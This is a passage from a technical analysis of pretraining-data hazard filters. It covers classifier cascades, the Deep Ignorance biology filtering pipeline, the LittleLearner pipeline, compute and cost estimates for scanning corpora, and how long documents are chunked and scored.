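Chen and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, adapted this method to pretraining data. They fine-tuned a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Sharma and colleagues had used for their later classifiers. To choose a threshold, they trained new models on the filtered data and compared how much weapons knowledge and how much useful knowledge the models lost. A chatbot developer would instead look at how many attacks get through and how many ordinary users get refusals.

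The filter modestly reduced weapons knowledge, and this result is the best public evidence that a method designed for chatbots can work on documents. It does not show whether a finished guard model would work unchanged. Chen and colleagues did not compare their classifier with one trained on expert-labelled documents or with an off-the-shelf guard model, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, a developer loses by starting from a chatbot method.

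### What adaptation requires

Training the classifier on documents is probably the most important step. In the HarmFormer study, HateBERT found only 29% of the toxic pages in the test before it was fine-tuned on labelled web pages, even with a tuned threshold.

The documents should come from the corpus the developer wants to filter. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing toxicity classifier on historical books and newspapers, where it gave higher scores to texts with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "army". They trained a new classifier, Celadon, on labelled samples of that collection. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes the full collection, warns that Celadon may need adapting before it works on web text.

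The developer then has to set a new threshold, because the guard model's default was set for a different mixture of texts and different consequences of mistakes. Wróbel and colleagues say that two versions of their smaller classifier differ only in how the threshold for crime was calibrated. The change cut false alarms from 1.20% to 0.63% of ordinary prompts, but recall on a set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70% to 56%. The newer threshold may suit a chatbot whose users resent false alarms, but a developer filtering out weapons knowledge might prefer the older one.

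The categories also need rewriting to describe what a text contains instead of what someone wants. For the bread filter, a chatbot rule covering requests for help baking a loaf might become a document rule covering texts that give quantities, rising times or oven temperatures. The list of permitted contexts needs review too. Education is a good reason to answer a student's question, but it can't exempt a document from a knowledge filter, because a textbook may contain the details that the developer wants to remove.

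### The case for shared definitions

Rewriting the rules has drawbacks, and there is a good argument for using one definition of harm for both the chatbot and its training data. If a company doesn't want its chatbot to explain something, it presumably doesn't want the underlying model to learn it from a web page either. One set of rules is easier to update than two, and auditors can check both safeguards against it. Developers can also use the rules to generate training data for both safeguards. Sharma and colleagues note that labelled examples generated from a constitution can train other types of safeguard.

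The drawback is that both safeguards then miss the same hazards. Sharma and colleagues compare their defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering holes in the others. If the constitution omits a hazard, the data filter will probably leave documents about it in the corpus, and the reply classifier will probably let the chatbot explain it.

Data filters also make different decisions from the guard models used with chatbots. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A guard model can allow the first request and block the second. A document filter has to keep or remove a whole textbook, even if it might help with both. A filter's mistakes are also harder to undo, because a company can update an overcautious guard model but has to retrain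 the language model to restore knowledge that a filter removed.

A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot classifier and the training-data filter to share a list of hazards but use separate labelling rules, training examples and thresholds. The company would then have one definition of what is dangerous, without assuming that a classifier built for conversations can recognise dangerous content in a scientific paper.

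## Filtering in stages

Developers can combine the low compute needs of a blocklist with the accuracy of a larger model by using a cascade. A filter that needs little compute reads every document and clears most of them. It passes the documents it flags to a filter that needs more compute, a step researchers call escalation.

### How errors combine

In the usual cascade, the developer removes a document only if every stage flags it. With *k* stages,

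overall recall = *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub> × … × *r*<sub>*k*</sub>,

where each *r* is a stage's recall on the hazardous documents that reach it. Suppose a blocklist flags 98.2% of hazardous documents and a classifier then flags 90% of those. The cascade removes 98.2% × 90% = 88.4% of the hazardous documents. The classifier never reads the 1.8% that the blocklist missed, so even a perfect classifier could not raise recall above 98.2%. Losses also build up as stages are added. Five stages with 95% recall each would remove only 77% of hazardous documents.

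False-positive rates multiply in the same way, which makes cascades useful. The alternative is to run the filters in parallel on every document and remove whatever any of them flags. The table compares the two designs on a corpus of a million documents, 100 of them hazardous. The assumptions are that the blocklist flags 8% of harmless documents, the classifier flags 1%, and their mistakes are unrelated.

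| Rule for removal | Hazardous documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist flags it | 98 | 79,992 | 0.1% |
| Classifier flags it | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both flag it | 88 | 800 | 10% |
| Either flags it | nearly 100 | 89,191 | 0.1% |

Requiring both filters to flag a document misses two more hazardous documents than using the classifier alone, but spares more than 9,000 harmless ones. Accepting a flag from either filter catches almost every hazardous document, but it also combines most of the two filters' false alarms. Maini and colleagues' web filter accepts either flag.

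In practice, filters tend to make mistakes on the same documents. A harmless virology paper may contain many blocklist terms and also look hazardous to a classifier, so a real cascade would probably remove more than 800 harmless documents. Overlap in the hazardous documents that the filters miss has a smaller effect. If the classifier also missed every hazardous document that the blocklist missed, the cascade's recall would be 90% instead of 88.4%, and the parallel design's would be 98.2% instead of 99.8%. A developer can avoid guessing by testing the classifier on documents that the blocklist has escalated.

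### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

O'Brien and colleagues built the best-documented cascade for hazardous text, which removes proxy knowledge about biological threats. To make its blocklist, they had Llama 3.3 70B read the 15,231 hazardous papers in their training set and list scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. They then asked the model whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. They kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in hazardous papers, a cutoff they chose on validation data. A term could be more common in harmless papers than in hazardous ones and still qualify, which helps explain entries such as "bioinformatics". The final list has 6,178 terms.

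A document with enough of these terms goes to the ModernBERT classifier. The researchers mostly give the rule as "two or more" terms in the paper and their blog post, but they write "more than two" in one sentence of the paper. The two rules treat documents with exactly two terms differently, so anyone reproducing the pipeline should check the released code.

The blocklist escalated 8.42% of the pretraining corpus (about 35 million of 410 million documents) and 9.36% of the annealing documents. At a threshold of 0.0105, the classifier then removed just over half of the escalated annealing documents, or 4.96% of all annealing documents. At a threshold of 0.5, it removed about one in five escalated annealing documents (2.02% of all annealing documents) but only about one in nine escalated pretraining documents (0.94% of the pretraining corpus). The difference makes sense because nearly a quarter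 of the annealing text comes from a collection of scientific papers, so its flagged documents are more likely to be real matches.

On the broader of two test sets, which includes web documents labeled by Llama, the blocklist had 98.2% recall and 44% precision. On the narrower set, which has only papers and rewritten papers, it had 98.0% recall and 58% precision.

The recall figure is less reassuring than it looks because the blocklist had already flagged every web document in the broader test, so it was bound to catch all 1,027 hazardous ones. The reported figures imply about 194 missed documents on each test set, so the web documents added no misses. The blocklist terms also came from papers in the same collection as the test papers. The test shows that the blocklist flags papers like those used to build it, but not how many hazardous web pages it misses. This is a serious gap because those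 misses limit the recall of the whole pipeline.

A rough check would be practical. Llama's labels imply that nearly 1% of the corpus is both flagged and hazardous. If the blocklist missed a tenth of all hazardous documents, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged documents would contain about 11 hazardous ones. Labelling that sample would take less than a seventh of the work that Llama did for the training set. People would still have to read the documents Llama marked as hazardous, because even a 1% false-positive rate would add about 100 false alarms to the 11 or so real cases.

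### What the classifier added

The researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter language model on each of several versions of the data. The table gives the results for the fully trained models. The last row comes from the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, which also covers a model missing from the paper's comparison.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Proxy knowledge | General knowledge | MMLU alone |
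|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.9% | 55.5% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist, then classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% | 43.9% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist | 31.0% | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 33.7% | 55.8% | 44.1% |

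The classifier's threshold is 0.0105 in every row except the last. "Proxy knowledge" is the average score on two versions of the WMDP biology questions. One version leaves out questions that models could answer from the options alone, and the other has the model rate each answer without seeing the other answers. "General knowledge" is the average score on four tests: the MMLU exam, everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and choosing a plausible continuation of a story (HellaSwag).

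All the filters clearly reduced proxy knowledge. Compared with the blocklist alone, adding the classifier throughout raised proxy knowledge by only 0.6 percentage points and the general average by 1.8 points. On these numbers, the classifier kept a lot of harmless text in the training data and let very little proxy knowledge back in.

Both differences are uncertain, though. Each version of the WMDP test has roughly a thousand questions, so chance could move the average by a point or more. Which pipeline appears to have left less proxy knowledge also depends on the version. The model with the classifier scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice version (35.3% against 35.4%) but higher on the other (25.7% against 24.4%).

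The gain in general knowledge is even harder to credit to the classifier. About three-fifths of it comes from LAMBADA, where scores can change a lot for other reasons. According to EleutherAI, the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score dropped from 63% to 47% during annealing. The gain was only 0.7 points on MMLU, which is closer to what people usually mean by general knowledge. Before annealing, the model filtered with the blocklist alone scored higher on MMLU, at 43.5%, than the model filtered with both the blocklist and the classifier, at 41.0%.

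The filter with the 0.5 threshold deleted the least text, but the model trained with it had a lower general average than the model trained with the stricter 0.0105 filter. This fits the researchers' view that models of this size can lose a fair amount of harmless text without much damage.

The 0.5 filter still produced about 60% of the blocklist's reduction in proxy knowledge while removing a ninth as many pretraining documents. The documents that scored between 0.0105 and 0.5 seem to account for about another three points of proxy knowledge, so a developer who wants low proxy knowledge can't keep them all.

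The replacement data is another reason to compare the rows cautiously. In the setup that used the blocklist for pretraining and both stages for annealing, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. They did this to keep the share of scientific text about the same. The classifier therefore helped supply safe text on neighbouring subjects as well as reducing false alarms. Supplying this text may be a large part of the classifier's value, but the experiment does not separate the two effects. A fair test would compare models trained on the same filtered data, one with approved scientific text as the replacement and the other with ordinary web text.

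The setup also shows that a developer can use different filtering stages in different parts of training. Running the classifier only on annealing data concentrates the extra checking where scientific text is most common, and it reduced the computation used for filtering from 0.83% to 0.61% of that used for training.

### When any stage can remove a document

Filters can run one after another and still follow the parallel rule, with any of them able to remove a document. Li, Zeller and colleagues did this in LittleLearner to reduce FineWeb-Edu to elementary-school material:

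1. A word rule used estimates of the age at which people learn each word. It dropped a document if more than 5% of its words had an estimated age above 12. About 10% of the words had no published estimate, so the researchers inferred one from how common the word was.
2. A fastText classifier assigned each remaining document to a school level.
3. A ModernBERT classifier, about 50 times as expensive, checked the roughly 266 million documents whose level matched the word rule.
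4. Another rule removed documents with advanced mathematical notation, such as exponents and integrals.
5. The remaining text came to about 100 billion tokens, more than the team needed, so the final selection avoided documents containing words typical of advanced text.

For the last step, the researchers gave each word *w* the score

log<sub>2</sub>(rate of *w* in advanced text / rate of *w* in elementary text).

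A score of 3 means the word is eight times as common in advanced text. Very rare words were ignored because their scores would depend on a handful of occurrences.

The notation rule removed only about 0.1% of the documents that reached it, but it covered a known weakness in the classifiers, which had little chance to learn formulas because the labelled data contained so few. A narrow rule for something the other filters miss makes sense when any stage can remove a document, but in a cascade where all stages must agree to remove it, the rule could only lower recall.

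The researchers call their design "precision-first", meaning that almost all the text it keeps should be suitable. In a test on 460 passages from textbooks and recommended reading, it kept none of the advanced passages and only about 35% of the elementary ones. On WeeBit, a separate collection graded by school level, it kept about 42% of the elementary passages and 2.5% (about 149) of the 6,000 advanced ones. About half of the advanced passages it kept were debris from web scraping, and only three clearly contained ideas that were too advanced.

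Judged as a hazard filter, the pipeline had nearly perfect recall and a false-positive rate of about 60%. The elementary passages it removed were longer than those it kept (a median of 205 words versus 115) and contained more long words. The final corpus therefore underrepresents the harder texts that elementary pupils read.

The team could accept this loss because it needed only 88 billion tokens from a much larger collection. A developer removing weapons knowledge usually wants to keep nearly all of the corpus, so losing 60% would be unacceptable. It might be tolerable for one small, risky source, such as a collection of virology papers, if the developer had plenty of other biology text.

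Adding filters can also make training data worse. Huang and colleagues first used a topic classifier that needs little compute to cut each of their web sources to less than 10% of its size, keeping only medical pages. They then trained encoders on further selections from one of these sources and compared their average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, across seven French medical tasks. Requiring both high educational value and many medical terms gave 81, compared with 59 and 78 for each requirement alone. But combining a filter for biomedical and clinical pages with a stricter requirement for medical terms gave 61, below the 64 and 71 that each gave alone. The standard errors range from about 4 to 16 points, so these rankings are tentative, but they are still a reason to test each added filter by training a model on the filtered data.

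### Which filter should run first

When every stage has to flag a document before the developer removes it, changing the order of the filters does not change which documents go, as long as the thresholds stay the same. It does change the cost. Suppose filter A costs *a* per document and flags a share *p* of the corpus, and filter B costs *b* and flags a share *q*. The average cost per document is

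- *a* + *pb* if A runs first,
- *b* + *qa* if B runs first.

Running A first is cheaper when

*a*/(1 − *p*) < *b*/(1 − *q*).

Each side is a filter's cost per document it clears. LittleLearner's classifiers differ in cost by a factor of 50. If the cheaper one costs 1 unit per document and flags 8.42% of documents, as the Deep Ignorance blocklist did, the cascade costs 1 + 0.0842 × 50 = 5.2 units per document, compared with 50 for running the expensive classifier on everything. If the cheaper one flagged 99% of documents, the cascade would cost 50.5 units per document, more than running the expensive classifier alone.

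The order also matters because every web page in O'Brien and colleagues' training set contained at least one blocklist term. ModernBERT might therefore give some ordinary pages strange scores if it ran before the blocklist. A developer who replaces the blocklist with a different fast filter has the same problem, and should retest the classifier on the documents the new filter escalates.

### Where to accept misses

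A developer has to decide how many hazardous documents the cascade may miss and how to divide those misses among the stages. When recall is high, the overall miss rate is roughly the sum of the stages' miss rates. If the blocklist misses 2% of hazardous documents and the classifier misses 8% of those that reach it, the cascade misses just under 10%.

The last stage should usually account for most of the hazardous documents that the filter misses. If the developer makes the blocklist stricter by requiring three terms instead of two, some hazardous documents will never reach the classifier and will stay in the training data. The main benefit is that the classifier has fewer documents to process. Raising the classifier's threshold also lets some hazardous documents through, but it saves harmless documents that the developer would otherwise delete. A small classifier needs little compute to process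 extra documents, so the blocklist should flag documents liberally.

The balance changes if the next stage is a large prompted judge or a human expert, since each false alarm then takes much more compute or time to review. An intermediate classifier can remove most of the blocklist's false alarms before that stage. It needs very high recall too, because any hazardous documents it misses never reach the judge or expert.

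Developers can also combine parallel and serial filtering. They can run several detectors that need little compute on every document, then send anything that at least one of them flags to an accurate classifier for the final decision. If a second detector caught half of what the Deep Ignorance blocklist missed in its test, recall at the first stage would rise from 98.2% to 99.1%. The second detector should work differently from the first, because another list of terms from the same papers would probably miss the same informal documents.

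### Sending borderline documents to a judge

A classifier's score lets a developer escalate more selectively. The developer sets two thresholds, keeps documents below the lower one, removes those above the upper one, and has a large model judge only the documents in between.

Suppose 60% of the hazardous documents reaching the classifier score above the upper threshold, 35% score between the two thresholds and 5% score below both. If the judge catches 90% of the middle group, the final recall for these documents is 60% + 0.9 × 35% = 91.5%. Deleting everything between the thresholds would raise recall to 95%, but it would also remove harmless text that the judge would have kept.

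About 2.9% of the roughly 89 million documents in the unfiltered annealing set score between the Deep Ignorance thresholds of 0.0105 and 0.5, so the judge would have to read about 2.6 million documents. That is about 35 times as many as Llama labelled for the training set.

Sending borderline web pages back to Llama with the same prompt would not correct the mistakes that ModernBERT learned from Llama's labels. A different model or a better prompt could correct some of them, but Anthropic's researchers found with their two-step filter that better test accuracy does not guarantee a better filter.

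This method misses errors among documents with very high or very low scores, as does labelling only borderline documents. For example, it would have deleted the harmless documents with top scores in Minder and colleagues' audit without further review.

The classifier's training labels can make the middle band less reliable. Li, Zeller and colleagues found that classifiers trained on Gemini's labels alone were more accurate, and let through less of the advanced text, than classifiers trained only on documents where Gemini and Llama agreed. The researchers suspect that requiring agreement discarded ambiguous examples near the boundary between school levels. A hazard classifier trained only on clear cases could have the same weakness, and its scores would then be a poor guide to which documents need a second reading.

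## What it costs to scan trillions of tokens

Each stage of a cascade misses some hazardous documents, so the main reason to add a cheap first stage is that running the best classifier on every document would cost too much. Whether the cost is too high depends mostly on how large the classifier is compared with the language model the developer is about to train.

### The scan compared with training

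Developers count computation in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations such as one addition. When a model reads a token, each of its parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Reading *D* tokens with a classifier of *P*<sub>c</sub> parameters therefore takes about 2*P*<sub>c</sub>*D* FLOPs. Training a model also involves working out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much computation as the reading. Training a model of *P*<sub>m</sub> parameters on the same tokens thus takes about 6*P*<sub>m</sub>*D*, and

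cost of scan / cost of training = 2*P*<sub>c</sub>*D* / 6*P*<sub>m</sub>*D* = *P*<sub>c</sub> / 3*P*<sub>m</sub>.

The number of tokens cancels out. What remains is a comparison of sizes:

| Classifier | Share of training a 7-billion-parameter model | Share of training a 400-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion parameters, such as ModernBERT-Large | 1.9% | 0.03% |
| 4 billion, such as the largest propella-1 | 19% | 0.3% |
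| 70 billion, such as Llama 3.3 | 333% | 5.8% |

The training half of the formula is close to at least one published figure. *Apertus* reports 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs for training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

Saving compute is a weak reason for the largest developers to put a blocklist in front of a small encoder. They could run the encoder on every document with about a three-thousandth of their training compute, and they wouldn't miss a hazardous document just because it lacked the listed words. A small laboratory training a 7-billion-parameter model also has enough compute to run the encoder on every document, but running a 70-billion-parameter judge on them all would take over three times as much compute as the training itself.

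### Corrections to the ratio

Several things can move the true figure a long way from *P*<sub>c</sub>/3*P*<sub>m</sub>.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. If a 400-billion-parameter model uses 20 billion per token, the small encoder's scan rises from 0.03% to 0.67% of training compute, and the 70-billion-parameter judge's scan takes more compute than the training run. The judge can also be a mixture of experts. Qwen3-235B, one of the teachers that Huang and colleagues used, runs 22 billion parameters per token, so using it as the judge would bring the scan down to about 37% of training compute.

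Developers also tend to collect far more text than they train on. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering, 20 trillion after removing duplicates and 15 trillion after further quality rules. The educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, kept 1.3 trillion. A developer who trained only on that subset but ran the hazard classifier on the original 36 trillion would use 28 times as much compute on classification as the ratio suggests. For the small encoder and the 7-billion-parameter model, that is about half the compute used for training. Running the hazard filter after the other filters avoids most of this extra compute.

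Long documents take more compute per token because of attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another. If the model compares every token with every other, attention adds about 4*Lnw* FLOPs per token, where *L* is the number of layers, *n* the length of the document in tokens and *w* the width of each layer. Some of Huang and colleagues' encoders have 22 layers, a width of 768 and 110 million parameters, not counting their word table. At that size, full attention would add 16% to the compute needed to read a 512-token document and about 250% for an 8,192-token document. ModernBERT avoids much of the increase because most of its layers compare each token only with nearby ones.

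The developer may also have to scan more than once. Changing a threshold takes almost no computation if the scores were saved, but a new definition of the hazard requires a new scan. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) shows a way to reduce the work of rescanning. It labelled 23.6 billion web documents (24 trillion tokens) by subject, page type and other properties, and published the labels so that anyone can select documents with a database query. Selecting every document labelled "mathematics" caught 97.6% of the pages from a list of vetted mathematics sites while selecting only 0.52% of the documents. Subject labels can't identify hazards, but the developer could reuse them as a first stage each time the definition changes.

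### The cost of a cascade

With three stages, the average cost per document is

*c*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + *e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>3</sub>,

where each *c* is what a stage costs per document it reads and each *e* is the share of those documents it escalates. Suppose fastText costs 1 unit, ModernBERT 50 and a 70-billion-parameter judge 8,750 (175 times as much as ModernBERT, in line with its size). If fastText escalates 8.42% of documents and ModernBERT a tenth of those, the total is 1 + 4.2 + 73.7, or about 79 units. The judge reads fewer than one document in a hundred and accounts for 93% of the cost. Even so, the cascade costs less than a hundredth of what running the judge on everything would.

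A cheap first stage saves money only if it filters out enough documents at the recall the developer needs. Essential-Web trained a basic fastText classifier as a baseline for finding mathematics pages. At one threshold, it caught 74.6% of them and passed on 3.8% of all documents. To catch 98.5%, it had to pass on 47.9%. With ModernBERT as the second stage, the cascade would cost 2.9 units per document at the first threshold and 25 at the second. Essential-Web did little to improve this classifier, and a better one would narrow the gap, but a cascade's savings still can't be judged without knowing its recall.

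### The accounts of Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues itemised the cost of their blocklist and ModernBERT pipeline, leaving out CPU work such as blocklist matching, which they consider extremely cheap by comparison.

| Job | FLOPs (× 10<sup>18</sup>) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling web documents with Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5 | 17% |
| Generating synthetic text for the training set | 133 | 51% |
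| Training ModernBERT | 6.1 | 2% |
| Running ModernBERT on flagged pretraining documents | 69.2 | 27% |
| Running ModernBERT on flagged annealing documents | 7.8 | 3% |

The filter's reported total is 2.62 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10<sup>22</sup> used to train one language model. Training took about 8.3*P*<sub>m</sub>*D* FLOPs instead of the standard 6*P*<sub>m</sub>*D*, mainly because it repeated some calculations to save memory. With the standard formula, the filter would come to about 1.2% of training compute.

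About two-thirds of the reported compute went to labelling and text generation by the large model, not to scanning. The largest item, text generation, is doubtful because the compute breakdown lists Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, but in the method description Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the papers. The compute listed would cover about 10,600 tokens for each of the roughly 90,000 rewritten texts with the 70B model, which is plausible for reading a paper and writing a new version, but over 90,000 tokens each with the 8B model, which is not. The researchers therefore probably calculated the figure for the larger model. If the smaller model rewrote the papers, the whole pipeline used closer to 0.45% of the training compute, and scanning accounted for a little over half of that.

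Each *e* in the formula for a cascade's compute should be a share of tokens, not documents. ModernBERT read 8.4% of the pretraining documents, but at 2*P*<sub>c</sub> FLOPs per token, its share of the filtering compute implies that it read about 87 billion tokens, or 17% of the corpus. The flagged documents must therefore be about twice as long as average, which makes sense because a longer document has more chances to contain two blocklist terms.

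Running ModernBERT on all the pretraining and annealing text would have taken about 4.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, or 1.4% of the computation used for training. The blocklist saved an amount equal to a little over 1% of the training computation. It also reduced false alarms, which may have been more useful.

Filtering looks much more demanding when measured in chip time instead of FLOPs. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used for AI, which is 2,880 chip-hours (usually called GPU-hours). Training one model took 15,632 GPU-hours. Filtering therefore took 18% as much chip time as training, about 22 times its share of the FLOPs. Each chip performed 558 trillion operations a second during training, but only about 25 trillion on average during filtering, even if the filtering run included every job in the FLOPs count. The chips probably spent much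 of the filtering run waiting for text to load or for the blocklist to finish. A team that ran the filter regularly could presumably speed it up, but a developer who plans from FLOPs alone may badly underestimate the chip time needed.

The labelling and text generation are one-off costs that don't grow with the corpus. For a dense 400-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same preparation would be about 0.0005% of the cost of training. The developer of such a model could label a hundred times as many documents, or use a much better teacher, at negligible extra expense.

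### Measured speeds

The formula can be checked against published timings from real scans. Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 H100-hours to run their educational classifier, a small encoder, over 15 trillion tokens. Training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model on the same number of tokens took around 6 million GPU-hours on similar chips, so the scan would have added about 0.1% to the GPU-hours used for training.

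The next table converts other timings to a common unit and scales them to 24 billion documents, roughly the size of Essential-Web. Most of these documents are around 1,000 tokens long.

| Tool | GPU-hours per million documents | GPU-hours for 24 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder of Huang and colleagues, on web pages | 0.3 | about 7,000 |
| Essential-Web's generative model, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.8 | 90,000 |
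| propella-1, 0.6 billion | 7.0 | 170,000 |
| propella-1, 4 billion | 10–12 | 250,000–300,000 |
| Qwen3-30B as a teacher | 69–78 | 1.7–1.9 million |
| Qwen3-235B as a teacher | 188–209 | 4.5–5.0 million |

The Essential-Web figure is for AMD's MI300X chip and the others are for H100s. Idahl and colleagues also ran their 4-billion-parameter model on 3,936 older A100 chips, labelling about 500 million documents in three and a half hours. That is 28 GPU-hours per million documents, almost exactly what their small benchmark on the same chip had predicted.

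These differences depend on how much a model writes as well as on its size. The smallest propella-1 model has only a few times as many parameters as the encoder, but it takes over 20 times as long per document because it writes out 18 labels. Essential-Web reports that replacing a 32-billion-parameter model with one of 0.5 billion made labelling only 3.6 times faster, although the formula predicts a factor of 64. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 then made it 10 times faster, and dropping the instructions from the prompt gave another factor of 1.4. Having the model output scores directly instead of writing words would have added a factor of 2.7. A hazard filter can use all of these speedups because it needs only one score per document.

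For encoders, compute depends mostly on document length. Huang and colleagues' classifiers took about 1.4 GPU-hours per million PDFs, nearly five times as many as per million web pages, but the PDFs were more than five times as long. Timings from different setups are hard to compare. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) reports 84 to 93 texts a second for ModernBERT-base, whereas the related French model that Huang and colleagues used processed around 900 web pages a second. The comparison within the fine-tuning study is more informative, and there language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters classified less than one text a second.

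Simple word-based filters don't need these chips. According to *MiniCPM4* (2025), fastText can process 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on one server with 80 ordinary processors. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes an even simpler filter, which scores documents by how common their words are. It processed 6 billion tokens in 35 minutes on 40 processors, which scales to about 730 hours for 15 trillion tokens on 80. A developer therefore gains little speed by choosing a plain word filter over a trained one like fastText.

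### The price of a prompted judge

Li, Zeller and colleagues estimate that labelling FineWeb-Edu with Gemini 3 Flash would cost $46 million, which covers seven readings of every sample rather than one. They multiplied 6.95 billion samples by $0.0066, the combined cost per sample of the original prompts and both tuned setups, which together contain seven prompts. The cheapest setup alone, at $0.0014 per sample, would cost $9.7 million.

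The number of samples, 6.95 billion, also looks too high. Dividing FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens by that number gives 187 tokens per sample, but documents in the full FineWeb collection average roughly 600 tokens. The researchers may have counted shorter passages or a larger release of the data. At 600 tokens per document, FineWeb-Edu would contain about 2.1 billion documents, and the cheapest setup would cost around $3 million.

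At current prices, one pass over 1.3 trillion tokens with Gemini 3.7 Flash would cost about $1.4 million without reasoning, a thirtieth of the published estimate. In batch mode, which is discounted for work that can wait, Google charges $0.375 per million input tokens until the price doubles on January 1, 2027. Reading the 2.1 billion documents would therefore cost about $490,000. Attaching a 1,000-token prompt to each would add about $790,000, though storing the prompt for reuse costs only a tenth as much. Google's ordinary output price at this tier is $3.75 per million tokens, so a ten-token verdict on each document would add at most $80,000, and 200 tokens of reasoning would add up to $1.6 million.

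Input alone for a full pretraining corpus of 24 trillion tokens would cost $9 million with Flash at the current batch price and $96 million with the larger Gemini 4 Argon, for which Google has charged $4 per million input tokens since December 1. An encoder as fast as the FineWeb classifier would need 9,600 GPU-hours to scan the corpus, which would cost about $29,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. If the encoder passed 1% of the tokens to Argon, that input would cost just under $1 million, over 30 times as much as the encoder's scan.

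## Long documents and how they are cut up

A scan's cost depends on how many tokens the classifier reads, so skipping part of each long document saves money. Skipping is often unavoidable, because an encoder can read only a limited number of tokens at once. Most web pages fit into ModernBERT's window of 8,192 tokens, but books, theses and technical manuals are too long, and they are likely to contain detailed technical knowledge.

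*A Survey on Long Text Modeling with Transformers* (2023) lists three ways to handle a text that is too long for a model. Truncation keeps only the beginning. Chunking cuts the whole text into pieces, and selection passes only some of the pieces to the model. After chunking, the developer needs a rule for combining the pieces' scores into one decision about the document.

### Reading only the start

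If the classifier reads only the start of a document, a hazardous passage further on cannot affect the score. This matters less when the opening indicates what the rest contains. *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (2022) compared models that read long texts with models limited to 512 tokens. The models that read long texts did much better on hospital records and human-rights cases, but only slightly better on newsgroup messages and partisan news.

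Truncation can work for harmful text too. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a guard model that compares each text with 100 stored examples, half of them harmful. One of its two parts reads only the first 256 tokens, yet it reached an AUC of about 0.79 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, because the harm ran through the whole prompt. The first, middle and last 256 tokens were about equally revealing. A thesis with only one hazardous section would be much harder to detect this way.

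Stories are closer to that case. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) describes an earlier contest to predict which trigger warnings a story needs. There, a simpler classifier beat Longformer, the encoder behind HarmFormer, because truncation had cut off some of the passages that called for a warning.

HarmFormer gained two F1 points when its window grew from 512 to 1,024 tokens. This gain is an average over all test pages, including those that already fitted into 512 tokens, so the gain on longer pages was probably bigger. Pages of more than 1,024 tokens presumably still have their ends cut off.

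### Averaging the chunks

Suppose a developer cuts a document into 16 chunks. One contains a hazardous passage and scores 0.95, and the other 15 score 0.02. The average is

(0.95 + 15 × 0.02) / 16 = 0.08,

while the highest score is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, averaging keeps the document and taking the highest score removes it. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 would catch it, but would also remove any document whose chunks all score 0.08, which might be ordinary chemistry. The problem grows with length. If the same passage were in a 40-chunk document, the average would be 0.04.

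Averaging works well for questions about the whole document, such as its subject, because random errors in individual chunks cancel out, but it is a poor way to find one bad passage.

Chen and colleagues' name matcher scores by density, which has the same weakness. One listed name in a 20-word post gives a density of 5%, while ten in a 10,000-word paper give 0.1%, although the paper may contain far more information. The two-term rule in O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist has the opposite bias. It tends to flag long documents and never flags a short post with only one term.

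### Taking the highest score

Most harm filters that split documents into chunks give each document the score of its highest-scoring chunk. O'Brien and colleagues split documents that exceed ModernBERT's window and flag a document if any chunk passes the threshold. *Towards Safer Pretraining* ran Perspective on chunks of 500 characters (fewer than 100 words) and flagged a page if its highest chunk score passed 0.4.

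This rule finds isolated passages, but every extra chunk is another chance for a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless document of *n* chunks is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per chunk, a harmless 40-chunk book has a 3.9% chance of at least one false alarm. If the chunks are ModernBERT's full size, deleting the book removes about 330,000 tokens of harmless text.

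Errors on chunks from the same book are correlated, though, because the chunks share a subject, an author and a vocabulary. A classifier that mistakes one chunk of a virology textbook for hazardous text will probably mistake others. *LaFiCMIL* (2023), a method for classifying large files, treats a document's chunks as correlated when making predictions.

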